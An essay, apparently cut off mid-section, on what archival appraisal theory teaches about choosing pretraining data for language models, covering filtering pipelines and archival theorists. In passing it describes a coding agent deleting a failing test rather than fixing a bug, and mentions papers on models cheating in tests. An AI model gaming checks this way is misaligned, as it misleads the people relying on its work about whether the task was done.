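# What archival appraisal theory teaches about choosing pretraining data for AI alignment

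## How archives and AI developers choose what to keep

Archival appraisal means judging which records have enough lasting value to keep. Archivists have argued about how to do it for roughly a century, because governments, companies and families produce far more records than anyone can store, and destroyed records can't be recovered. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now do something similar with text. They collect billions of web pages, discard most of them and train a model on the rest. Some developers also choose text for the values a model might absorb from it, which raises questions similar to those archivists have had to answer in public, sometimes in court.

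### Records, appraisal and disposition

The Society of American Archivists defines a record as information on some medium that people use to extend their memory or to support accountability. Most records are by-products of work, such as a clerk's paid invoice or a ship's surgeon's list of the sick. An archive is the portion of these records that someone keeps for its long-term value, and the word also names the institution that holds them. In *What are archives?*, the International Council on Archives cautions readers not to treat an archive as objective truth, because each record reflects the outlook of whoever made it.

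The US National Archives permanently keeps only 1 to 3% of federal records. It would keep an executive order, for example, but not a receipt for pencils. In Britain, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health, government departments send no more than 5% of the records they create to the national archive at Kew, and even that fills about a kilometre and a half of shelving a year. Some of the rest go to local or specialist archives, but the great majority are destroyed. Archives keep so little because shelf space and money are limited, and because historians need to be able to find the important records among the trivial ones.

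Archivists use appraisal to decide which records to keep. The Society of American Archivists lists factors they may consider, including where the records came from, what they contain, how complete and authentic they are, and what it would cost to preserve them. Under the National Archives' 2007 appraisal policy, staff consider whether the information is unique, whether the decision it documents set a precedent, and whether the records are still readable. The policy describes future research interest as the hardest factor to determine and gives cost a significant role only in marginal cases. Staff must use informed judgement rather than add up points. Few archivists would now deny that someone has to choose what to keep, though they disagree about which kind of value should come first.

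Disposition is the keeping, transfer or destruction of records after appraisal. The related term "disposal" includes transfer to an archive as well as destruction, according to the Society of American Archivists' entry *disposal*. According to the glossary entry *disposition* from the InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, appraisal determines whether a record goes to an archive or is destroyed.

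In the United States, federal agencies follow a formal procedure to decide which records to keep. They may not destroy any record, however trivial, without the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. Standing schedules cover many common kinds of records. For everything else, under the National Archives' *Federal Records Management* guidance, the agency submits a records schedule, which lists kinds of records and proposes how long to keep each. An appraiser asks questions, may ask to see examples, and writes a report that gives reasons. If the schedule would let the agency destroy records that no earlier schedule covers, or destroy records sooner than an earlier schedule allowed, the National Archives publishes a notice and the public has 45 days to comment. Staff answer the comments in writing. Once the Archivist approves the schedule, the appraisal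 dossier becomes a permanent record, which preserves the reasons for destroying files even after the files are gone.

Archivists also care about provenance, meaning who created a body of records, in what setting, and how it reached its present keeper. Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, borrows the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson's example of a newspaper cutting in a foreign ministry file. The cutting on its own shows what a newspaper printed, but its place in the file suggests that officials saw the article and connected it with the business at hand, which may matter far more to a historian. Moving the cutting to a folder of cuttings on the same subject would leave its text unchanged but remove that connection.

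After the French Revolution, the directors of the Archives nationales sorted papers from ministries, monasteries and exiled princes by subject, place and reign. Afterwards, nobody could establish where many of the documents had come from. Duchein traces the rule of keeping each creator's papers together to a French circular of 1841.

### One web page on its way into a model

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Suppose a retired dockworker in Liverpool has posted his memories of a 1972 strike on a small local-history site. The page is about 300 words long and includes some dialect and one swear word. Whether a model learns from it depends on a series of choices, which developers carry out with software because no team could read every page.

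The first step is the crawl. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that periodically copies large parts of the public web, so they mostly don't choose which sites are visited or how often. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, uses snapshots from 2013 to 2024. If the crawler missed the dockworker's site in all those years, no later step on the same snapshots can recover the page. Developers do exclude some whole sites themselves, using blocklists for spam and pornography.

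Next, software extracts the text from the page's code and drops menus, advertisements, headers and footers. In doing this, developers choose what counts as part of the page. If the dockworker's name and the site's title are in the header, they may be dropped too, leaving text that resembles the cutting outside its file.

A classifier then scores how likely the text is to be in the wanted language, and developers set the minimum score for keeping it. Li and colleagues kept pages that scored above 0.5 for English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, used a minimum of 0.87 on a different classifier. For Hindi, where web text is scarcer, the pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) starts with a broad, rough classifier to avoid losing usable pages too early. A high minimum gives a cleaner corpus but probably excludes more pages that are in dialect or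 mix languages.

Deduplication removes copies, so if five snapshots captured the strike page unchanged, one version remains. More than three quarters of what Li and colleagues collected was exact copies. Near-copies are harder, because someone has to choose how alike two pages must be before one is deleted. State-by-state salary calculators differ only in a few numbers, and few people would miss most of them. But specialist texts that share a vocabulary can also score as similar. In the band of highest similarity, the usual method wrongly flagged 37.5% of cases in one test, and the more cautious method in *CuraWeb* still wrongly flagged 28%. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) acknowledges the argument that deduplicating across a whole corpus can delete a lot of good text. It does so anyway, on the reasoning that a much larger supply makes up for the loss, but exempts small datasets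 already confirmed as high quality.

The word "appraisal" best fits the quality filter, which usually combines simple rules about form with a trained classifier. The conventional rules discard a page if, for example, it has 50 words or fewer, or if letters make up too small a share of its characters. Li and colleagues found that such rules removed mathematics and technical writing, so they loosened some, dropped others, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules altogether. They made no separate exemption for local history. Their version kept 87.3% of the pages that reached this step, while the conventional version would have kept 32.6%. A few thresholds therefore decided whether some 21 billion pages were kept.

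Using a classifier also means choosing whose writing sets the standard. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes one popular choice, which is to keep text that resembles sources such as Wikipedia. OpenAI instead built WebText, the corpus for its early model GPT-2, from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. The *CuraWeb* pipeline scores writing, coherence and completeness with a small model trained on labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to 500,000 documents, so its standard for good writing is roughly GPT-4o's. Filters also differ in how much they remove. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* removes about 3% of the English text, while the scoring step in *CuraWeb*, which includes a safety score, removes about a third, although the figures are not directly comparable because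 the starting pools differ. Readers therefore learn very little when a developer says only that it "filtered for quality", without giving the standard or the amount removed.

When developers filter for toxicity, they choose what counts as offensive and whether context matters. The makers of C4, a widely used corpus built from a single 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, excluded every document that contained a word on a list of "bad words". If the dockworker's swear word was on the list, the whole page would be removed. The makers of The Pile, a corpus from the volunteer group that became EleutherAI, mostly documented toxic language and left it in. More recent pipelines tend to use trained models. For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content, which can in principle use the sentence around a word to judge it.

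The counts for *CuraWeb* give an idea of the proportions.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 184.9 |
| After removal of exact copies | 41.4 |
| After the site blocklist | 39.1 |
| After rules about form | 34.2 |
| After scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety | 23.2 |

That is one document in eight, before the removal of near-copies and a final round of sampling. But more than half of the distinct documents were left, a far larger share than a national archive keeps.

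After choosing which pages to keep, developers still decide how much of each source to include in the training mix and whether to show the model some texts several times. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a published training run, the developers set each source's share by its size on disk and repeated no documents. This gives the most influence to whoever built the largest source, even though size seems a neutral criterion. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite policy, in which developers deliberately increase the model's exposure to text they consider high-value. Archives have no close equivalent, because an archivist can't make a treaty count for more by keeping extra copies.

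Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix. The learning rate usually falls during this stage, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for an earlier Olmo model, so each further batch of text changes the model less. For *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. Developers choose midtraining text according to which abilities they want to strengthen. The Olmo 3 team favoured mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included worked instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage of training. Such a mix would probably not include the dockworker's page.

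Up to this point the model can only continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ettinger and colleagues report that, for the largest model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

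### Choosing text for values

Developers mostly judge these choices by the resulting model's abilities. They train small models on competing versions of a corpus and keep the version whose model scores best on tests of knowledge, reasoning or code. Li and colleagues justify their selection this way, citing an average gain of 1.8% over rival corpora.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values it is meant to follow, and it is separate from capability. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug may be very capable and still badly aligned. Developers have left alignment mainly to post-training. But by then the model has learned from trillions of tokens, including abusive forum threads and many stories in which machines turn on their makers, and some developers suspect that habits formed this early are hard to train away. So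 they have begun to remove text they don't want a model to learn from and to add synthetic documents, which a model writes to a developer's specification, such as accounts of an AI system that stays honest under pressure. Controlled experiments have started to measure how far this changes behaviour.

Selecting data for values is harder to check than selecting it for skills. Developers can use a mathematics test to see whether a filter improved a model's mathematics, but before they can test whether a filter made the model more decent, someone has to define decency, and people who disagree with the definition will want to know who chose it.

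The usual place to look would be a data card, a short structured description of a dataset that covers where the data came from, what it contains, how its makers processed it and what uses they intended. Datasheets and data statements serve much the same purpose.

Any selection of this kind, in an archive or a corpus, raises four questions: who chooses, by what test, with what record, and answerable to whom. Federal procedure specifies all four for a file that a US agency wants to destroy. For the page about the strike, it is difficult to say even who chose, because Common Crawl picked the sites, someone else compiled the blocklist, the notion of good writing came from GPT-4o, and a team of engineers set the thresholds. Developers also inherit one another's decisions. The subtitle of *OPEN-1B* calls the training run fully auditable, but its developers relied on the quality filters already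 applied to their source datasets and did not filter again.

Desai and colleagues find that most pretraining datasets come with little information about how or why their makers made such choices. Makers who do answer for their choices tend to answer only for what they included. The Allen Institute, for example, invites people to ask for their personal information to be removed from Dolma, an earlier corpus. Such a request could help the dockworker get out of a corpus, but it wouldn't explain why the page was left out.

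## Theory: what makes a record worth keeping

Archivists have argued longest about what makes a record worth keeping. The main proposals date from 1922 to 1998, and most began as criticisms of an earlier one.

Suppose a developer has collected web texts about AI and has room for only some of them. The collection includes science fiction, such as a fan-site story about a ship's computer that locks out its crew, and safety papers, such as one on models that cheat in tests. It also has news, including forty copies of one agency report about a chatbot that gave bad medical advice. The rest is company statements, such as an announcement that extra testing will delay a launch, and forum posts, such as a long thread in which users of a companion app complain that an update changed its personality. These texts are invented, and the archivists had nothing like them in mind, so applying their criteria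 takes some guesswork.

### Leaving the choice to the people who made the records

Hilary Jenkinson, who worked at Britain's Public Record Office, published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922. At the time, the War Office alone had hundreds of tons of paper stored in a London suburb. The Spectator's *War Archives* (1922) repeated an estimate that the official documents of the First World War equalled in bulk everything the Record Office had held in July 1914.

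Jenkinson argued that archives can be trusted as evidence because of how they come into being. A clerk writes a letter to get something done, and the office files it in case somebody needs it again. Neither is thinking of future historians. Jenkinson called this quality impartiality, which is a misleading word because the letter may be full of lies. Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, explains that routine business has no aim beyond the transaction, so its records contain no message for posterity. A historian can therefore learn things from them that the writers did not intend to tell.

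Jenkinson also held that records depend on one another, as in his example of the newspaper cutting. The record of a ministry's decision is usually spread over minutes, drafts and letters. An archivist who removes some of these documents breaks connections between them, and what remains reflects the archivist's idea of what posterity needs. Jenkinson objects to an archivist destroying a document "because he thinks it useless", in a passage quoted at length in Duranti's *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory* (1994). He accepts that the office that made the records may destroy them, but only if it considers its own practical business and doesn't think of itself as producing historical evidence.

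Jenkinson's working rule for the office was that a stranger should be able to carry on from the files if an accident wiped out the whole staff. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, sees this rule as the main explanation for Jenkinson's reputation for wanting to keep everything. Jenkinson expected the office to prune its files well before they reached the archive, and wanted everything left in them kept. He also thought that nobody could predict what later historians would find useful, and that historians who advised on selection would favour their own subjects.

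Jenkinson would probably say that most of the illustrative pool isn't archives. The story, the news report and the company statement were written for readers. The company's archives, in his sense, would be the emails in which staff argued about the delay, and those aren't on the web. The forum thread comes closest, since people posted to get a problem fixed and the site kept the posts in sequence because a forum needs them that way. He would let the site's operator delete whatever the site no longer needed, then keep all the rest, including the insults.

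Other archivists admired the manual but rejected this part of it. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook (1999) points out that even Jenkinson's friends opposed him on appraisal, two of them in a volume published in his honour. The fullest attack came from two Americans, Boles and Greene (1996), who argue in *Et Tu Schellenberg?* that Jenkinson's unselfconscious clerk is an idealised Victorian. Senior officials, from US presidents to the presidents of small colleges, write with future historians in mind and purge files for reasons unrelated to business. American law also does not leave the choice to these officials. In a dispute over FBI case files that began in 1979, a federal court told the National Archives to help decide what had historical value.

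Boles and Greene's most damaging point against Jenkinson comes from his own manual. He wanted archivists to prevent unmanageable accumulations of records by giving administrators "a number of carefully framed regulations" on what to destroy. Boles and Greene reply that giving such instructions is practically the same as destroying the records yourself.

Britain tried something close to Jenkinson's system. After the Grigg committee reported in 1954, departments reviewed their own files first, on the assumption that what still mattered to administrators would also matter to researchers. Paul Rock, in *Brief history of record management at the National Archives*, looked for the policy files behind post-war criminal justice. He found none on the decision to appoint the Wolfenden Committee, whose report led to the decriminalisation of homosexuality in England, and none on the founding of the Crown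 Prosecution Service. The gaps don't show who destroyed the files, or why. But if administrators and historians needed the same files, ones like these should have survived.

Hohmann defends Jenkinson as incomplete rather than wrong. Jenkinson established that selection always loses something, and he admitted that he had no suggestion for reconciling it with impartiality. His practice was also less strict than his theory. In *British Archives and the War* (1944), a paper read to American archivists during the Second World War, Jenkinson summed up the archivist's creed as "the sanctity of evidence" and said that the archivist's part was to conserve every scrap of it. The same paper describes helping the national waste-paper drive and recommends "intelligent elimination". When the Record Office moved about 2,000 tons of documents out of London, its staff had to rank them, giving priority to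 unprinted classes of primary importance, with some allowance for historians' tastes and popular appeal. The staff weren't choosing what to destroy, but records left behind could easily have been destroyed in the Blitz.

### Choosing for later users

Between 1930 and 1952 the US federal government created seven times as many records as it had from 1776 to 1930. Theodore Schellenberg, who became director of archival management at the US National Archives, thought European theory offered little help with such quantities. He called Jenkinson "an old fossil" in a letter, and according to Tschan, Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous".

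*The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) distinguishes between a record's primary and secondary value. A pension file has primary value only as long as the pension office needs it to pay the pension. Its secondary value is its later usefulness to other agencies and private researchers, and only this justifies keeping it in an archive.

Schellenberg divided secondary value in two. Records have evidential value when they show how the body that made them was organised, what it decided and what it did. He took care to separate this from Jenkinson's sense of evidence, in which records are trustworthy because of the way they reached the archive. Schellenberg meant only that the records were about something worth documenting. Records have informational value when they contain information about the people, things and events that the body dealt with. One record can have both kinds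 of value.

An archivist finds evidential value by working out which offices made the decisions, which functions were the agency's real business and which records summarize the steps in between. Schellenberg had been records officer at the Office of Price Administration, which ran wartime price controls and rationing. Staff there used this kind of analysis to cut the records of its main programmes to less than 1% of the total. Schellenberg considered the test hard but definite, because no archivist doubts that some minimum account of how a government worked should survive. He also warned that important matters tend to leave worse records than trivial ones, because people settle the important ones in meetings or by telephone.

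Archivists judge a record's informational value by three tests, applied in a fixed order. The first is uniqueness, or whether the same information exists elsewhere in as full and usable a form. The second is form, which covers how concentrated the information is and whether people can use it without special equipment. Importance comes last because an archivist judging it is, Schellenberg wrote, "in the realm of the imponderable". For example, the National Archives kept the original US census schedules from 1790 to 1880, although published statistics already met most scholars' needs. It kept them because a scholar following an immigrant group across the country can identify its members only by their names, which the statistics leave out.

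Schellenberg argued that standards of value can never be exact, and that archivists shouldn't even apply them with complete consistency, because one archive may then keep what another discards. He still wanted archivists to rely on analysis rather than intuition, and to compare a group of records with every other source on the subject before asking whether those records matter. A quality filter that scores each web page on its own leaves out that comparison. He also thought no technique could make deciding on value "a mechanical operation", as such a filter is meant to do.

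In the illustrative pool, the company statement and any safety papers by the company's own staff would rank high in evidential value, because they show how the company made and justified a decision. Schellenberg would not have relied on the statement alone, since he noted that agencies' reports on themselves are brief and contain little that is unfavourable. The uniqueness test would remove thirty-nine of the forty news copies. The forum thread would probably pass that test, since nobody else wrote down what the update was like for the app's users, and a few hundred such threads would be worth more together than singly. Whether to keep the story about the ship's computer would depend on the test of importance alone, since a historian of popular fears would want it but an engineer wouldn't.

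A record's importance is hard to judge because it changes over time. *Imponderable Matters* (Lockwood, 1990) examines how the National Archives used Schellenberg's tests. In 1961 an appraiser judged most of the files of the US Cadet Nurse Corps, a Second World War programme, to be disposable because researchers were unlikely to be interested in them. The files survived only because the appraiser also recommended keeping them while members of the corps were alive. In 1984 a doctoral student asked for them. By 1988 women's history was an established field, and the archives decided to keep most of the files permanently.

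Luckily, somebody could still check the judgement against the files in this case. Lockwood notes that an appraiser in 1960 who overlooked women's history could have thrown out much material on women and would probably not have mentioned women in the report, since written reasons include only what the writer noticed. Schellenberg also had blind spots. He advised against keeping records for scientists because he thought they were unlikely to use an archive, and he considered punch cards and tapes less worth keeping because reading them required expensive machines.

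He never claimed the tests would prevent such mistakes. His safeguards were to bring in specialists, as the National Archives did for 65,000 cubic feet of old government accounts, and to let institutions disagree, so that one archive might keep what another threw out. Developers who start from the same crawl and reuse one another's filters have largely given up the second safeguard.

### Choosing for society

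By the 1970s some archivists had concluded that records should not be selected by following researchers' interests. F. Gerald Ham, the state archivist of Wisconsin, complained in *The Archival Edge* (1975) that archives were collecting haphazardly. In a phrase that Tschan quotes, he called an archivist who selects by research interest "nothing more than a weathervane" in the winds of historiography. Ham also rejected Jenkinson's approach of letting the creators of records choose what to keep, writing later that it deals with the volume and complexity of modern records by ignoring them. He wanted archivists to act as historical reporters for their own time and to aim for a record that represents the whole of society. Helen Samuels later developed this into joint planning between institutions.

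Ham would probably have started with what the pool of AI texts lacks. It may contain nothing by people paid to label training data, or by people whose loan applications a program rejected. He would have wanted those accounts before another copy of the news report, since the pool already has forty.

But an archivist who wants a representative record has to choose what it should represent. A pool that matches the number of people involved will differ from one that matches the number of texts written, and both will differ from one that gives most space to the most consequential events. Ham's critics also worried about where the archivist's role would stop. An archivist who creates records to fill gaps is producing evidence, and Jenkinson's case rested on archivists not doing that. In Ham's defence, a planned collection may be as lopsided as a haphazard one, but someone has to write the plan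 down, so others can object to it.

The German archivist Hans Booms proposed that archivists select records by asking what the society that produced them had considered significant. He thought that records have no value in themselves, and that the value people give them reflects both personal opinion and the attitudes of their society. He also thought that selecting for future research required archivists to be clairvoyant. His approach has an advantage over Schellenberg's test of importance because the evidence already exists. Archivists can find out what people were arguing about in 1980 without having to predict what historians will want in 2080.

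Booms first planned to use opinion polls and studies of social change for this purpose, but gave up the plan as unworkable. Having committees of historians review his documentation plan did not work either, because they kept picking the records most useful for their own research. He then proposed judging records by the functions of the bodies that a society sets up to meet its needs.

Developers have already tried a crude form of his first idea. OpenAI relied on Reddit votes for WebText, which let contemporaries, or at least those who used Reddit, decide what was worth reading. In the illustrative pool, this method would keep the news report and a story with a large following. It would drop a safety paper that two hundred people read, even if the paper later turned out to have described a problem before anyone else took it seriously. People often misjudge what matters in their own time, and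 those whose opinions are recorded are seldom typical.

Cook, who worked at Canada's national archives, developed the turn towards functions into macroappraisal. An archivist using it first studies what institutions do, how they are structured, and where they and citizens affect one another. The archivist then decides which of those functions matter most, finds the offices that carry them out, and looks at the records last. In a passage that Tschan quotes, Cook says the aim is to find "the most important societal structures, functions, records creators", and the processes that create records, rather than research value.

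For the pool, this would mean listing the ways a society deals with AI before reading any documents. The list might include building models, testing them, selling them, regulating them, reporting on them and living with them. The safety paper documents testing, and the statement documents the decision to sell. The forum thread would rank high because it shows how a company's decision affects the people who have to live with it. An appraiser could discard most of the news if it only repeats what these texts contain. Whether to keep the story would depend on whether the list included imagining AI.

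Cook's critics say that this moves the judgement without removing it. The Canadian archivist Terry Eastwood asked what a significant creator is significant in relation to. Tschan agrees, and thinks the approach still relies on Schellenberg's values, with importance to society replacing importance to historians. Cook could accept part of this, since he never claimed that value was in the records and wrote that archivists bring their theories of value to them. There is also a practical argument for moving the judgement from pages to functions, which is that outsiders can read and dispute a ranking of fifty functions but not separate verdicts on a billion pages.

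### Whether to judge value at all

By 1994 archivists had many methods of appraisal, but Duranti thought they had argued about how to assign value to records without asking whether doing so was consistent with what archives are. She concluded that it wasn't. If every document in an archive depends on the others, each is necessary to the whole and none is worth more than another. Any ranking must therefore come from outside the archive, from a view about content. The same is true of macroappraisal, because an archivist who picks a creator for its importance assumes that an important creator produces important content.

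Duranti accepts that archives may discard some records, but she distinguishes selection from the attribution of value. In Roman offices before the third century, she writes, staff routinely replaced detailed documents with summaries and rough notes with finished texts. This selection concentrated the meaning of what was left because it followed from how the documents worked together, and nobody had to decide which events deserved to be remembered. Her worry about attributing value is political as well as logical. Archives help to hold governments and other bodies to account, and archivists can't both protect that evidence and decide what it is worth.

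In her view, the developer went wrong before considering any of the five kinds of text, by starting from a pool "about AI", which is a collection by subject. Whoever assembled it separated the thread from the rest of its forum and the statement from the company's other announcements, much as the archivists of revolutionary France sorted papers by topic. A developer who followed her would take each site as its owner had kept it and not rank its parts.

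Boles and Greene wrote their article as a reply to Duranti, and most of it disputes that archives have a fixed nature from which anyone could deduce such rules. Rome had no printing press, so it needed a safe place for the one true copy of a law. The United States has thousands of printed copies of its laws, and they would keep their force if the National Archives burned down. Boles and Greene compare Schellenberg to Galileo, who reported what he saw when it didn't fit the inherited theory. (They then have Copernicus build on Galileo's observations, although Copernicus died twenty-one years before Galileo was born.)

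Boles and Greene's better argument is about scarcity. Jenkinson trained as a medievalist, and when few documents survive from a period, losing one may destroy the only trace of a connection. Modern offices produce so much paper that the same connection usually shows up in several places, and weeding may even make it clearer. Boles and Greene concede that evidence can't establish whether this is true, and that the connections in a particular file may be as fragile as those in a medieval one. Developers who deduplicate a whole corpus make the same assumption, but they can check it more easily, because they can train models on the corpus with and without the duplicates.

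### Itemising the decision, or counting use

Both archivists who wrote that reply also made proposals of their own. In *Exploring the Black Box* (1985), Boles and Julia Marks Young tried to break down the decision to keep a record, which archivists often made by feel. They grouped its elements under the value of the information, the cost of keeping it, and the implications of the decision for the archive itself, such as setting a precedent or upsetting a donor.

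The list highlights considerations that get less attention in the grander theories. In the illustrative pool, the forum thread does well on information but may take a lot of work to keep, because somebody ought to check it for names and medical details. The company statement takes little work to keep, but keeping it while dropping critical news would also have implications if the company is the developer.

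However, a list of elements doesn't determine how much weight each one should get. Two archivists can agree about every element of the thread and still disagree about how much privacy should count against rarity. If the archive scores the elements and adds them up, the total hides that disagreement. But Boles and Young's approach is useful even without a total, because it shows which element people disagree about.

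Greene instead looked for something archivists could measure. Boles and Greene had already said that the test of an archival theory is its utility, and in *The Surest Proof* (1998) Greene applied the same test to records, arguing that use is the best available evidence of their value. Archivists know which kinds of records their readers request better than they know what posterity will need or how society is structured. If nobody has opened a certain type of file in decades, the archive should hesitate to take in more.

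Developers who choose text by its effect on a model's test scores already apply a version of this. They would discard the story and the forum thread first if they tested coding ability, but both might matter a good deal, for better or worse, if they tested how the model behaves when someone asks it about machines and people.

An archive that counted requests might well have judged the Cadet Nurse Corps files useless until 1984. Use also depends on what an archive keeps and describes, so a count can't capture demand for files it destroyed or never listed. A defender of Greene could answer that every rival criterion also fails on such files, and that a count at least lets an archive discover some of its mistakes. That seems right for common types of record with many readers, but the argument is much weaker for rare material, where the only request in thirty years may be an important one.

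### Someone upstream has already chosen

These disputes were never settled, but they undermined the idea that archivists can avoid deciding what to keep. If an archivist doesn't choose, the choice may fall to the record's creator or a salvage officer with a waste-paper quota, or bombing may destroy the records. Tschan notes the irony that German bombs destroyed many of the First World War records that had prompted Jenkinson's manual. Jenkinson could leave the choice to administrators, but in doing so he endorsed their reasons for making it.

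The same is true of the pool of AI texts. Before the developer saw it, the forum's moderators had removed some posts, the company's lawyers had reviewed the statement, and the newspaper had put its better reporting behind a paywall. A developer who keeps the pool as it arrived adopts those decisions.

Archivists also disagreed because they had different purposes in mind and different people to serve, and they didn't always say so.

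| Whose criterion | What the kept record is for | Whose needs come first |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkinson | Carrying on the work, and so unselfconscious evidence of it | The office and its successors |
| Schellenberg | Research into government and the life of the time | Government, then scholars, then the public |
| Ham | A balanced picture of a period | Future readers in general |
| Booms | What people thought significant at the time | The society that made the records |
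| Cook | How institutions and citizens affected each other | Citizens as well as institutions |
| Duranti | Holding the creator to account | Anyone with a claim against the creator |
| Greene | Answering the questions that people bring | The archive's actual users |

The table has no row for Boles and Young because their list works for any purpose an archive chooses. Most of the disagreements among the others look less like contradictions when read alongside the right-hand column. For example, Schellenberg's tests are poor at serving a plaintiff, and Duranti's principles give little help to someone writing a history of nursing. Similarly, when a developer calls text "high quality", no one can judge whether a filter got it right until the developer specifies what the text is for and whom it should serve.

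### Jenkinson and the unfiltered corpus

A developer who wanted to train on the unfiltered web could borrow Jenkinson's argument and say that nobody knows which texts will turn out to matter, that every filter depends on someone's judgement, and that an unfiltered corpus reflects people as they are. The point about judgement is especially strong for texts about AI. A company that sorts criticism of its industry from its own announcements has a stake in the result, like an agency deciding which of its own files to keep.

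But Jenkinson's argument had conditions that a web crawl doesn't meet. Archives had to accumulate naturally in the course of business, unlike the objects a museum collects. A crawl is a collection, because someone designed it and it visits some sites more than others. The records also had to stay in the custody of whoever made them or a legitimate successor, with the connections between them intact. Text extraction removes much of the context, and a training run typically mixes up what is left. Above all, the writers were not supposed to have the eventual reader in mind. Much of the web is written to persuade, sell or rank well in a search engine. People who publish about AI today can also guess that a model will read their work, and some may write with that in mind.

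Even if a crawl met every condition, its records would be used differently from an archive's. An archive keeps a dishonest letter so that a reader can recognise the dishonesty and learn from it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the letter's words, and whether it also learns that the letter is dishonest depends on what else is in the corpus. Jenkinson's reasons for preserving the worst posts in the forum thread are therefore reasons to keep them available to consult, but they don't show that a model should be trained to write them. Without filtering or weighting, the pool's existing proportions also determine what the model sees most. If the pool held a thousand stories about murderous computers for every safety paper, the model would train on that ratio without anyone having chosen it or having to defend it.

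Jenkinson's position therefore doesn't justify training on everything, but much of it still supports keeping everything. A developer can filter heavily for training and still store the unfiltered pool, or at least what it needs to reconstruct that pool from the original crawl. Storing text digitally costs far less than storing it on paper, although copyright, privacy and laws against some kinds of material would limit what a developer could legally keep. Someone who suspected that critical news was missing from the pool of AI texts could then compare the original texts with those selected, as the National Archives could with the nurses' files in 1988.

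## Case histories: planning a record instead of sifting what arrives

A developer who stores the unfiltered pool can go back to texts that a filter removed, but not to texts that the crawl never reached or that nobody wrote. In the 1980s some American archivists tried to deal with such gaps through what they called a documentation strategy, which reversed the usual order of work. They would first decide what an adequate record of some activity should contain, then look for it wherever it might be, and arrange for someone to make it if necessary.

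### A record that no single archive holds

Helen Samuels, then the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the moon landing to explain why archives should plan together. President Kennedy made the commitment, NASA coordinated the work, contractors built the craft, MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory built the guidance system, and scientists at many other places solved particular problems. All of them left records in their own files. In *Who Controls the Past*, Samuels (1986) writes that the collection documenting the moon shot exists as a unit "only in the mind". She thought moving everything to NASA would be artificial, because MIT's records also belong to MIT's history. But if each archive appraises its own records without regard to the rest, several may keep the same report while the only copy of something else is lost.

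Samuels distinguished three levels of planning. A collecting policy is one archive's written statement of the subjects and kinds of material it wants. In a collecting project, several archives work together for a limited time to find existing records of something that has ended, such as the invention of the transistor or Harry Truman's presidency. A documentation strategy covers something still going on, such as labour unions in the United States, and has no end date. Because the activity continues, planners can ask the people involved to keep better records, or to make records they would not otherwise make.

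A strategy starts with research into the activity, before anyone surveys the surviving papers. "The concern is less what does exist than what should exist," Samuels writes. A strategy for the history of computers, for example, might call for records of every first-generation machine, but only of key or typical machines from later generations. The planners might want everything from laboratory notebooks to advertisements for a pioneering machine, but only technical reports and manuals for many others. They would deliberately seek little or nothing on the rest. If a chosen machine's records were lost, they would look for another machine that met the same criteria. Samuels accepted that such a plan would disappoint some people, because meeting everybody's needs would mean going back to saving everything.

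### From a first meeting to a revised plan

*The Documentation Strategy Process* (Hackman and Warnow-Blewett, 1987) turned the idea into a procedure. Larry Hackman, New York's state archivist, wrote the general model, and Joan Warnow-Blewett supplied a case study from the physics history centre where she worked.

One of Hackman's examples is health care in a particular region. A few archivists and health policy experts invite hospital and health-plan administrators to a meeting, where they agree on the plan's scope and who else should take part. The group should include people who create the records, people who look after them and people who use them.

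The group then finds out which records the hospitals create, which ones archives already take, which ones are regularly destroyed, and why. It also looks for needs that no existing record meets. From this it drafts a statement that names the participants, describes the evidence they used, and lists the information they wanted but couldn't get. In the statement, the group also recommends actions for perhaps the next two to five years, assigns each one to someone, and sets a target date for revising the document.

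The group usually can't give orders, so it relies on persuasion. It might ask a hospital to change its filing, open an archive or sign an agreement with an existing one. It can also go through people the hospital already listens to. For business records, Hackman suggests the state business council and the editors of trade journals. The participants report back on what they have kept and destroyed, and the group revises the plan, redrawing its boundaries if necessary. Hackman considers the model valid only if a group can keep up this reporting and revision.

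### Physics

The most successful example is older than the theory. In the late 1950s some American physicists worried that historians would have too little to work from. Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi had died without giving a historian a long interview, and history textbooks almost ignored modern physics. In 1959 the American Institute of Physics, an umbrella body for physicists' societies, set up a committee, which found that physicists ignored or destroyed their papers because they thought their publications were a sufficient record, and that archives avoided modern science. According to a 1961 national guide, Fermi was the only twentieth-century physicist whose papers were known to be in an archive.

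The institute asked the National Science Foundation to fund a two-year project, which began in July 1961 and covered American physics from 1890 to 1940. Its staff listed 1,250 physicists, using signs of professional standing such as honours, elected offices and papers in the *Physical Review*. They wrote to them, or to their surviving families and colleagues, to ask what papers existed and explain why scholars might want them. They also asked some physicists to write autobiographies and interviewed others.

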